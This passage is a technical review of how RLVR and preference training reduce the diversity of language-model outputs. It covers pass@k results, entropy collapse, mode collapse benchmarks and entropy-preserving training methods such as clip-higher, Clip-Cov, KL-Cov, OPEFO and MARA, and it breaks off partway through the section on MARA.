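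The model trained on 616 similar problems still matched the full run's accuracy (45.1% compared with 44.1%), but its pass@64 was lower (69.6% compared with 74.4%).

### Does training remove solutions that the base model could find?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt at a problem. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more problems. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

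To see how such a reversal can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to 0.1%, so average pass@1 rises from 5% to about 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems. The trained model almost certainly solves the first but has only a 23% chance of solving the second, so its average pass@256 is about 61%.

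*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They used a KL penalty and occasionally replaced the reference model with a more recent copy of the policy. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original model failed however many attempts it had. Gains were largest where the original model was weak, and pass@k fell on some maths tasks where it was already strong.

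*ProRL* shows that RLVR can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't establish that longer training is the reason, because the run also differed from earlier ones in its tasks and its measures against entropy collapse. The disagreement is partly about which tasks to test. A model may already have seen many kinds of competition maths before RLVR, so it has less to discover there than in an unfamiliar logic puzzle.

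Cui and colleagues take a position between the two. They accept that a ceiling exists if entropy runs out, but attribute it to the loss of entropy rather than to a basic limit of reinforcement learning.

*Revisiting Entropy* (final version July 2026) shows how much the answer can depend on the training settings. On its five maths benchmarks, which contain 872 problems in total, the base model solved 707 at least once in 64 attempts. It solved 732 after training with one update per batch but 677 after training with four, even though its average accuracy on single attempts had more than doubled in the latter case. These counts are converted from the published percentages.

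The published averages don't show the loss on MATH500. In the run with four updates, pass@64 averaged over the five benchmarks rose from 68.4% to 71.3%. Each benchmark counts equally, so a gain of seven problems on the 30-problem AIME 2025 outweighed a loss of 24 on the 500-problem MATH500. The researchers had also used AIME 2025 to choose which checkpoint to evaluate, which may have inflated the result there.

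Training on maths could also hurt performance on other tasks. On an instruction-following benchmark, even the run with one update per batch lowered pass@64, the share of instructions the model followed at least once in 64 attempts, from 80.5% to 72.9%, although average accuracy rose from 22.7% to 30.2%.

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) summarizes two other results from 2026. Liang and colleagues found that pass@1 can improve while variety and pass@k at high k decline. Yuan and colleagues linked the loss of variety to continued training on problems that the model already solves. The second finding fits the earlier analysis of GRPO, which showed that GRPO's scaling magnifies the few remaining updates when nearly all answers are right.

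Nothing in the RLVR objective should make pass@k fall on the training problems, since a policy gets more reward by solving more of them. A fall has to come from how training works in practice. A policy may commit too early to a wrong answer, or updates on one problem may damage its answers to another. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attributed the fall to this interference between problems and to a tendency for the leading solutions to crowd out the rest.

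Pass@k can also overstate how well a model reasons. With enough attempts, a model may reach the correct number through faulty reasoning, and a program that checks only the final answer will count that as a success. This probably raises base models' scores most, because their answers vary more.

### Sudden failure late in training

Most of the studies above describe a gradual loss of variety, but Huang and colleagues report runs in which accuracy on the 2026 AIME improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. This happened with both Qwen and Phi models and with five training recipes, two of which penalized the policy for moving away from a reference model.

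They explain the drop as a loss of reasoning strategies, which they define by how responses affect one another during training. For each response i, let U(i) be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. The coupling between two responses is

K(i, j) = U(i) · U(j)

If training reinforces response j with advantage A and learning rate η, the log-probability of response i changes by about ηA·K(i, j), where K(i, j) is the coupling between the two responses. If the coupling is positive, reinforcing one response also makes the other more likely. Two responses are neighbours if their coupling is positive and they have nearly the same couplings with every other response in the sample. They belong to the same strategy if they have exactly the same set of neighbours.

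This definition doesn't refer to what the responses say, so Huang and colleagues checked it against recognizable solution methods. They had another language model label the method used in each of a set of correct answers by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to MATH-500 problems. Pairs of answers that used the same method had much stronger positive couplings than pairs that used different methods. Groups defined this way are therefore a reasonable stand-in for methods, although they depend on which responses are sampled and on the model's current parameters.

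Tracking the strategies directly during training is too expensive. The researchers instead calculated an index from v(i), the gradient of each response's log-probability with respect to the logits:

index = ‖Σ v(i)‖² / Σ ‖v(i)‖²

The index is about 1 when the responses have little in common and equals the number of responses when their gradients are identical. With 16 responses per problem, the maximum is 16. The alarm threshold was 1.013, based on the normal variation in models before RLVR. In GRPO training, the index passed this level early, then rose sharply before accuracy fell.

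The index is a plausible warning sign, but it doesn't count strategies, and a model that broke down and began repeating the same text would also produce similar gradients. The researchers also probed their models with prompts and found that different strategies had become harder to elicit, which is more direct evidence. Mesh Learning, their method for keeping strategies in balance, avoided the sudden drop.

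### How far the theorem explains the failure

Huang and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem that GRPO and two related methods will, with high probability, soon put nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. A second theorem gives the minimum number of strategies needed for a given accuracy. They argue that training must eventually push the number of strategies below this minimum, and that accuracy then collapses.

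The first theorem assumes plain gradient descent and a policy that generates new responses after every update. Real training usually rescales the gradients and often makes several updates per batch. The theorem also assumes particular relationships between the learning rate and the length of responses. These are roughly realistic, and they hold with a learning rate of one in a million and responses of 1,000 tokens.

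The assumption about ties matters more here. The proof assumes that different strategies have different average advantages, on the grounds that an exact tie has probability zero. But if a program gives every right answer a reward of 1, two strategies that always succeed have exactly the same advantage under GRPO. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a policy that chooses between two equally reliable methods, which is the case closest to a deliberate mixture.

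The predicted speed of collapse is also doubtful. The proof shows that a quantity related to the size of the policy gradient is almost never exactly zero, but then relies on it being large. A gradient can be tiny without being zero, and it usually shrinks as a model stops making mistakes.

The two theorems also make incompatible assumptions about how quickly the policy changes. With the same learning rate and response length, the first proof would allow a strategy to take over within a few updates. The second assumes that probabilities change by only about 0.1% over 1,000 updates, which is too little for the policy to lose most of its strategies.

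A model can also lose strategies without losing accuracy. If it solved each problem with one reliable strategy, its accuracy would be perfect. The second theorem sets a minimum number of strategies across the whole test set, and one per problem is normally enough to meet it at the accuracies in question.

The theorems therefore don't explain the sudden drops. The experiments do show that a long run can lose accuracy as well as variety, even with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The drop didn't occur on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to each question having four possible answers, which violates a condition of their second theorem. But that theorem doesn't establish the link between strategies and accuracy, so the reason for the exception is still unclear.

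### Model size and length of training

Greater size did not prevent entropy collapse in the range of models that Cui and colleagues tested. Entropy fell close to zero in models with 0.5 billion parameters and in one with 32 billion. Their covariance rule suggests that a larger model could lose entropy faster on the same problems, because it more often gives the right answer a high probability from the start. Harder problems could offset this, so comparisons between sizes need to control for difficulty.

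The other entropy measurements come from smaller models. *Revisiting Entropy* used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues' main experiments used models with 4 and 7 billion. All of these models are small compared with leading commercial systems, so predictions about the largest models are extrapolations.

Studies of large-scale reinforcement learning have focused on accuracy. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with computing power. They fitted S-shaped curves and used them to predict the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run. Some changes to the training recipe altered where the curve levelled off, while others altered only how quickly it got there.

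That result limits what Cui and colleagues' comparison of algorithms can show. They found the same relationship between entropy and accuracy with three ways of estimating advantages, but other parts of the training recipe can still change the maximum accuracy. An accuracy curve also can't show whether a model whose accuracy has levelled off still uses several solutions or only one.

The effect of training length is just as hard to isolate. Cui and colleagues' models changed little after the first third of training. The *ProRL* model kept improving for more than 2,000 steps, and Huang and colleagues' models improved and then failed. These runs used different tasks, models and safeguards, and a "step" can mean one update in one study and several in another. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to continue one run with the same settings and measure outcomes at regular intervals.

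## How much variety do language models lose in preference training?

A finished chat model usually gives much less varied answers than the base model it came from. On tasks that included poems, stories and summaries, two families of open models lost between 62% and 76% of their variety in meaning during training. Preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers, caused part of this loss. More of it came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned to imitate example answers.

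Reports of this loss of variety go back at least to 2022, when a pseudonymous writer called Janus described mode collapse in a post cited in *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF. According to Karouzos and colleagues, RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) listed low entropy as a known characteristic of models trained with RLHF.

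### How alike the answers are

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked 20 chat models for ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. Two answers counted as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names didn't count as a different answer. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this standard and trained a classifier on them to judge the rest. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8 different answers out of ten, GPT-4o gave 2.9 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.7.

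Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1 gave 5.2 different answers with 8 billion parameters and 3.2 with 405 billion. Developers may train the sizes differently, so this is only weak evidence that size itself reduces variety.

Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and as a group their answers varied more than those of most of the models. They named eight different cars as the best of 2023, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five published samples. The models look narrow compared with a group of people, but the researchers point out that one person asked five times would probably repeat the same car too.

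In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar answers are both within and across models. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests from real users, and scored how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts get 1 and unrelated ones get about 0.1. Within one model, the average similarity of answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models it averaged 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models once wrote exactly the same motto. Switching models may therefore not help a user much if they want a different idea.

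These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this using answers from 43 of the original study's models. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas to the same prompt had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do seem to repeat ideas, but a similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of repetition than it appears.

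Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. The original plot seemed to show two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Of the 43 models' answers, 90% used a river, 3% used weaving, and the rest used a variety of other rare comparisons. The answers are heavily concentrated, but people might also choose the river most of the time, and no one has a reliable human baseline. The researchers tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

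### Which stage removes the variety

These benchmarks tested finished models, so they can't show what training changed. In 2025, Peter West and Christopher Potts compared models before and after training, and summed up the result in their title, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. Two other studies followed models from one training stage to the next.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the variety in poem continuations written by Tulu 3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Their score is 100% minus the average similarity between answers. It fell by about half at each training stage, from 45% for the base model to 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO, the method used in the preference stage, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

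Karouzos and colleagues compared three versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The table shows how much variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

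The Think version learned from reasoning examples written by only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with examples from a wider range of sources, which typically restored about 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct, which had more left to lose, than from Think, and the two versions ended up with similar amounts. The loss a study attributes to preference training therefore depends on how much variety the model had beforehand.

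RL-Zero skipped both earlier stages and went straight to RLVR. It kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but an AI judge found its stories no better than the base model's. The same judge preferred the stories from Think and Instruct more than 97% of the time.

### Narrow examples and fixed formats

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce its examples in roughly the proportions they occur. If two similar teacher models wrote all the examples, a model that learns them perfectly will still produce outputs with little variety. The Olmo results fit this explanation, but Think and Instruct also differed in other ways, including their preference data.

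*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports the idea that the training examples matter more than the training method. It reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low.

Another possible cause is the chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) as evidence that templates reduce variety. They tested a different part of the format by making the Think models skip their written reasoning. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but the final answers became no more varied, apart from small gains in variety on stories and instruction-following. The reasoning format therefore wasn't the main cause in Olmo. The template stayed in place, so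 the experiment didn't test its effect.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. To see whether this affects preference data, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. In four other datasets, one of them labelled by GPT-4, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time.

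The researchers call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

r(y) = quality(y) + α log ref(y)

Under a KL penalty, the target distribution becomes

G(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( quality(y)/β )

When two answers are equally good, typicality bias raises the reference model's odds between them to a power greater than 1, which puts the more common answer further ahead. Estimates of α from the HelpSteer data ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, a 70/30 split in the reference model would become 99.7/0.3.

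That calculation greatly overstates the effect, because the estimate of α used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the equivalent α is 0.0057, and the split is only 71/29. A split of 99.7/0.3 would require a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, so the bias could still matter a great deal in practice. Some of the bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing, which a correctness rating doesn't capture.

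Reward models can introduce their own differences. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer, and found that reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well when the answers were of similar quality. Part of that drop is automatic, because correlations shrink when the ratings cover a narrower range. Any real errors in the scores matter most when β is small.

### Preference collapse

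Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that RLHF would misrepresent people's preferences even with a perfect reward model. Such a model is usually trained so that the difference between two answers' scores equals the log of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If 51% of people prefer A to B, the difference is log(51/49), or about 0.04. Putting this difference into the earlier formula for the odds under a KL penalty gives

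G(A)/G(B) = ref(A)/ref(B) · (51/49)^(1/β)

If the reference model is evenly split, the target gives A 51% of the probability at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when minority preferences nearly vanish from the policy.

The penalty doesn't always favour the majority, though. If the reference model gives A only 10% of the probability, the target at β = 1 still gives A only about 10%, even though most people prefer A. Xiao and colleagues are mainly concerned with this bias, which comes from the reference model.

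Their experiments are less convincing on whether minority opinions disappear. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and found that the reference model often gave one text nearly all of the pair's combined probability. As they suggest, this may happen because longer texts have lower probabilities. This imbalance is weak evidence about opinions, because a model can express a common opinion through millions of texts that are each very improbable.

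Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the policy's odds match people's preferences. The simplest form made the small model OPT-1.3B write extremely improbable text, with a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options per token) of over 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. A version that applied the bonus only to texts that were plausible under the reference model avoided this problem and reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% in Llama-2-7B and 41% in OPT-1.3B.

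### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping?

Base models make more mistakes than preference-trained models, and most measures count mistakes as variety. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all answers and then among only the correct ones. On instruction-following, 83% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted. The share was 57% to 64% on maths, 38% on one programming benchmark and less than 10% on another. Most of the measured loss in programming therefore came from removing wrong answers.

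Stories and recommendations can't be checked against an answer key, but *NoveltyBench* includes a score that credits only answers that are both new and good. Llama 3.2 1B, which gave the most varied answers, scored 2.8 out of 10, below GPT-4o's 3.3. Gemma 2 2B scored highest, at 4.6, and gave 5.7 different answers out of ten, about twice as many as GPT-4o. Poor writing therefore accounts for some of the extra variety in small models, but not all of it.

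According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) finds that preference-tuned models show more variety than other models when only high-quality answers are counted.

### Are the other answers gone, or only hidden?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how people use a model can't by itself undo the loss of variety. But they tested only one such change, suppressing the model's written reasoning, and other experiments have recovered a lot of variety through prompts.

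Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models to give several answers at once, each with a probability, which they call verbalized sampling. On creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. For Tulu 3 after DPO, it raised the variety score from 11% to about 30%, or two thirds of the base model's level.

Much of the gain may come simply from asking for several answers. Human raters scored the variety of jokes from 1 to 4. Jokes from separate requests scored 1.83, those from a request for a list scored 2.93, and those from a request for a list with probabilities scored 3.01. The probabilities made more difference for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers to simple questions when asked to list them all, and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.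 Both prompts had a limit of 100 answers.

Asking a model to be original is less reliable. In *NoveltyBench*, a system prompt that asked for unique answers barely helped, but three models reached about the variety of the human group when they were asked for a different answer and could still see their earlier ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their strongest rewordings lowered the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but didn't significantly increase the number of ideas. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that simple changes to prompts and sampling weren't enough to restore variety in book reviews and code.

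Many of the alternatives therefore remain in the model, but prompting for a list doesn't make its answer to the original question random again. A model writing a list can avoid repeating earlier items, but it might still give every user the same list. The theory behind verbalized sampling assumes that a collapsed model returns a single most likely list of answers and probabilities. A person or program then has to draw from that list to make the choice random.

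If later training pushed a policy's split between two answers from 70/30 to 99/1, the model might still give the odds as 70/30 when asked, and a program could use those numbers to choose an answer. Without the program, users would get the first answer 99% of the time.

It is also unclear how well the probabilities a model states match those it had before preference training. When Claude 4 Sonnet assigned probabilities to the names of US states, the averages over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. But a model could estimate these frequencies from what it has learned about how often people mention each state, without access to its own earlier probabilities. A better test would record a model's probabilities for several answers before preference training and check whether any prompt could recover them afterwards.

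## Can entropy be kept up during training?

Several methods keep a language model's token entropy from collapsing, at least while they are in use. They change the training updates rather than the score for each answer, for example by adding an entropy bonus or weakening the updates that reduce entropy most. Their designers wanted better exploration and judged the results mainly by accuracy on maths problems. None of the experiments below measured whether a policy kept choosing between equally good answers in fixed proportions.

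### A fixed entropy bonus

The oldest method adds an entropy bonus to the training objective, equal to α times the average token entropy, and keeps α constant. It works well in robotics and games, but in language models a good value of α is hard to find. Cui and colleagues found that the bonus had little effect on entropy at 0.0001 and 0.001, and that entropy exploded at 0.01. At 0.005 entropy stayed steady, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. A KL penalty towards the reference model also kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy.

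An entropy coefficient that works in one project may fail in another. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.005 in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, and entropy exploded at step 40. The same model lasted about 400 steps with twice that coefficient in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*.

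Much of the trouble with an entropy bonus comes from the size of the vocabulary. Suppose a model chooses between two sensible tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, for an entropy of 0.33 nats. Making the two equally likely would add 0.37 nats. Spreading 5% of the probability evenly over 100,000 meaningless tokens would add 0.76 nats, so the bonus for junk is about twice as large. If this happened at every position, a 1,000-token response would contain about 50 junk tokens.

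Jiang and colleagues found that after entropy exploded, their model's probabilities for the first token were nearly uniform across the whole vocabulary. The generated text was mostly meaningless, and entropy was high at almost every position. They suggest that one odd token makes the next one harder to predict, so the uncertainty spreads along the response.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, tested the effect of vocabulary size in an artificial task with 100,000 actions. The entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. Shen also proved that, for a simple softmax policy, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the total entropy of the response. A fully collapsed policy can therefore learn almost nothing more, which is why researchers keep looking for better ways to maintain entropy.

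### A bonus that adjusts itself

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) replaces the fixed coefficient with a minimum entropy. The developer chooses a target H*, and training adjusts α to meet it. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, α is adjusted to minimize

E[ −α ( log π(a) + H* ) ] = α ( H − H* )

where H is the current entropy. The coefficient therefore falls when entropy is above the target and rises when it is below.

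The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) applies the idea to language models, with a target of 0.2 in several experiments. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, the coefficient goes up by a fixed step whenever entropy is below the target and down by the same step otherwise. The bonus applies only while entropy is below the target. The earlier run that kept most of its entropy with about the same accuracy used this rule.

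A single target doesn't suit every model, because entropy at the start of training depends on the model, the data and the sampling temperature. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, therefore set the target to a fraction of the starting entropy. They also found that a stronger bonus improved accuracy on hard competition problems but reduced it on easy ones. Their method gives each prompt its own coefficient:

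α · max(0, ρ − g) / ρ

Here g is the share of sampled answers that are correct, and ρ is a threshold the developer chooses. On four maths benchmarks, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 46.0% with plain GRPO to 55.4%, and its pass@32 from 66.0% to 76.0%.

This formula gives no bonus to prompts that the policy answers reliably. If such a prompt has two right answers, the method does nothing to keep the policy using both when updates on other prompts change how often it gives each one.

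Shen's remedy also adjusts the coefficient and computes entropy only over the more likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. The bonus then no longer rewards spreading probability over the rest of the vocabulary. In the artificial task, the modified bonus helped even when few actions were optimal.

### Looser limits on rare tokens

The usual clipping bound of 0.2 lets a token's probability rise from 0.01 to only about 0.012 in one batch, but it hardly restricts a token whose probability is already 0.9.

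*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper bound to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. This change, known as clip-higher, lets a token with a probability of 1% rise to 1.28% in one batch. Reaching 50% then takes at least 16 batches, compared with 22 under the old bound. In tests that added the recipe's components one at a time, clip-higher increased entropy and raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on the 2024 AIME from 36% to 38%. The complete recipe reached 50%.

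Hao and colleagues found that raising the upper bound further can reverse the fall in entropy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that clip-higher preserved entropy in a long training run. But *Part I* (2025), which compares common training techniques, notes that developers have little guidance on when to use clip-higher or how high to set the bound. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the early gains from clip-higher faded as training became unstable.

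Clip-higher does little to preserve a deliberate mixture. In a 70/30 choice between single tokens, the usual bound would let the more likely token rise to 84% in one batch, or the less likely one to 36%. Clip-higher raises those limits to about 90% and 38%, which gives more extra room to the token that is already ahead. Real updates are usually much smaller than either bound allows, so clipping would rarely affect such a choice.

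### Holding back a few tokens

Cui and colleagues trace much of the fall in entropy to a tiny share of the tokens. Their covariance rule suggests a score for each token in a batch:

score = ( log π − average log π ) × ( A − average A )

In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. A method called Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens with scores between 1 and 5, equal in number to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov penalizes changes to the probabilities of the highest-scoring tokens. The penalty applied to 0.2% of tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

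KL-Cov kept entropy at more than ten times the level where it plateaued under plain GRPO. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the larger one. Clip-Cov reached 40.4% and 50.3%. These gains don't always appear in other studies. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Clip-Cov scored 43.0% and KL-Cov 44.5%, against 44.2% for the baseline. Cui and colleagues themselves saw no relationship between the entropy level they set and accuracy.

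The formula also shows which tokens these methods affect. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token with probability 1 then has a log-probability only 0.3 above the average. The largest advantage in a group of eight is 2.65, so no token in a right answer can score above about 0.8. Scores above 1 come from unlikely tokens in wrong answers, where both factors are negative. Clip-Cov therefore mainly stops training from making rare tokens even less likely.

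In a 70/30 choice between two right answers, the tokens that decide between them would both score below zero. Clip-Cov would not act on these tokens, and neither would KL-Cov if enough other tokens scored higher. Neither method would then prevent training from reinforcing one right answer more than the other.

### Balancing the updates

On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO) adjusts the update for every token. It uses a version of Hao and colleagues' formula to estimate how much each token's update will change the entropy. It then adds up the estimated increases, U, and the estimated decreases, D, and computes

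λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

Updates that raise entropy get a weight of 1 + λ, and updates that lower it get a weight of 1 − λ. If the estimated increases total U = 4 and the estimated decreases total D = 6, then λ is 0.2 and both weighted totals are 4.8, so the estimated net change in entropy is zero.

The table shows the OPEFO paper's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy is an average over six maths benchmarks, and pass@32 is for the 2024 AIME.

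| Method | Accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Fixed entropy bonus | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Clip-higher | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 62.4% |

OPEFO kept entropy stable and had the best results, but its lead is small. The AIME has 30 problems, so OPEFO's advantage in pass@32 over GRPO with one update per batch is about a third of a problem. The researchers also chose each method's checkpoint by accuracy on the same benchmarks they report.

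Switching GRPO from eight updates per batch to one raised accuracy by 4.6 points, twice the gain from adding OPEFO afterwards. Entropy still fell to nearly zero in both GRPO runs, along very similar curves, so a large gain in accuracy doesn't require higher entropy.

The fixed bonus had the lowest pass@32, about three problems below GRPO with eight updates, so extra token entropy evidently doesn't always help a model find more solutions. The size of the gap is uncertain because the same run's published pass@16 is lower than its pass@8, which is impossible if both come from the same set of answers.

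### Choosing where to add entropy

At many positions in reasoning, only one token makes sense, and randomness there just causes mistakes. Some methods therefore add entropy only where several tokens would make sense.

Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, measures entropy over only the most likely tokens, which together hold a set share p of the probability. It regularizes only the positions where this entropy is highest. It penalizes the squared distance from the starting entropy rather than always rewarding more entropy. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SIREN raised average accuracy from 44.2% to 46.1%, and the accuracy of a majority vote among several answers from 48.7% to 54.6%.

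Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, also look at how close the two most likely tokens are. Part of their score for a position is

2 p(2) / ( p(1) + p(2) )

where p(1) and p(2) are the two highest probabilities. This is 1 for an even choice, 0.6 for 70/30 and 0.02 for 99/1. Positions with high scores get more of the entropy bonus, and a further penalty applies if their average entropy falls below a set fraction of its starting level. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, majority-vote accuracy rose from 35.5% with GRPO to 41.6%. The accuracy of single answers was 32.7%, almost the same as the 32.4% from Zhang and colleagues' adaptive bonus.

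Both methods can fail to raise entropy at a choice that has already collapsed. If p is 0.9 and one token has reached 91%, the calculation leaves out every other token and gives an entropy of zero, so the bonus can't bring the alternatives back. PAEC also gives a position less weight as its probabilities become more uneven.

Other methods give larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions. Hao and colleagues found that this can make entropy collapse faster than it does under plain GRPO. Updates at those positions tend to change entropy the most, up or down, so strengthening them also strengthens the updates that lower entropy.

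Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, come closest to measuring outcome entropy. They sample several responses to each problem, group them by final answer and compute the entropy of the groups. But they use this entropy only to order the training problems, starting with those the model answers most consistently, so a model that stopped giving one of two right answers would lose no reward. To slow collapse, they add a KL penalty at low-entropy tokens.

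### Do these methods preserve a choice between outcomes?

An entropy target usually applies to an average over all tokens, and a single decision has very little effect on that average. At 0.2 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has 200 nats of entropy. A choice between two answers contributes at most 0.69 nats, or about 0.3% of the total. If the model came to give the same answer every time, slightly more varied wording would keep the average on target.

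An entropy bonus can keep a choice random even when it depends on a single token, because the bonus applies to that token too. But it pushes two equally rewarded options towards 50/50. Developers who wanted a 70/30 split would have to counteract the bonus or use a different method.

The published results give little evidence about whether models keep producing a variety of right answers. Zhang and colleagues reported a rise in pass@32, which means that their model solved more problems within 32 attempts. It could have done so without continuing to use several right answers to the same problem. Majority-vote accuracy is even weaker evidence of variety, since it can improve when a model gives the same right answer more often.

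### What happens when the method is switched off?

If training and the method end together, the model's weights stop changing, so its entropy stays the same. Entropy could fall if training continues without the method. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by training a model with one of these methods, turning the method off, and tracking the distribution of answers as training continues.

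The closest evidence comes from OPEFO. Its λ stayed positive throughout training, so the unadjusted updates would still have lowered entropy. The average λ was only about 0.001, so even a slight imbalance may cause collapse if it persists over many updates. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues removed the penalty for falling below the minimum entropy, majority-vote accuracy dropped from 41.6% to 38.8%, and they suggest that entropy at the selected positions had kept shrinking.

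Once one of these methods stops, ordinary GRPO resumes, and entropy could fall as it does in runs that never used one. It would probably fall more slowly in a policy that already makes few mistakes, but if the split of probability between two right answers had drifted, the reward would not restore it.

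## Can the objective be changed so that variety is what it rewards?

Several training methods change the objective to keep a policy producing a mixture of answers, either by changing the reward for each answer or by choosing a distribution for the policy to match. The target mixture varies by method. If two answers are equally good but the base model produces one nine times as often as the other, some methods aim for an even split and others aim to keep the 9-to-1 ratio.

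### Extra reward for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues designed MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation) by working backwards from the odds formula for a KL penalty. The developer chooses a threshold for what counts as a good answer. In each batch, MARA finds the good answer z that is most probable under the reference model, and gives every good answer y the reward

new reward = r(z) + β ( log ref(z) − log ref(y) )

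Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards.

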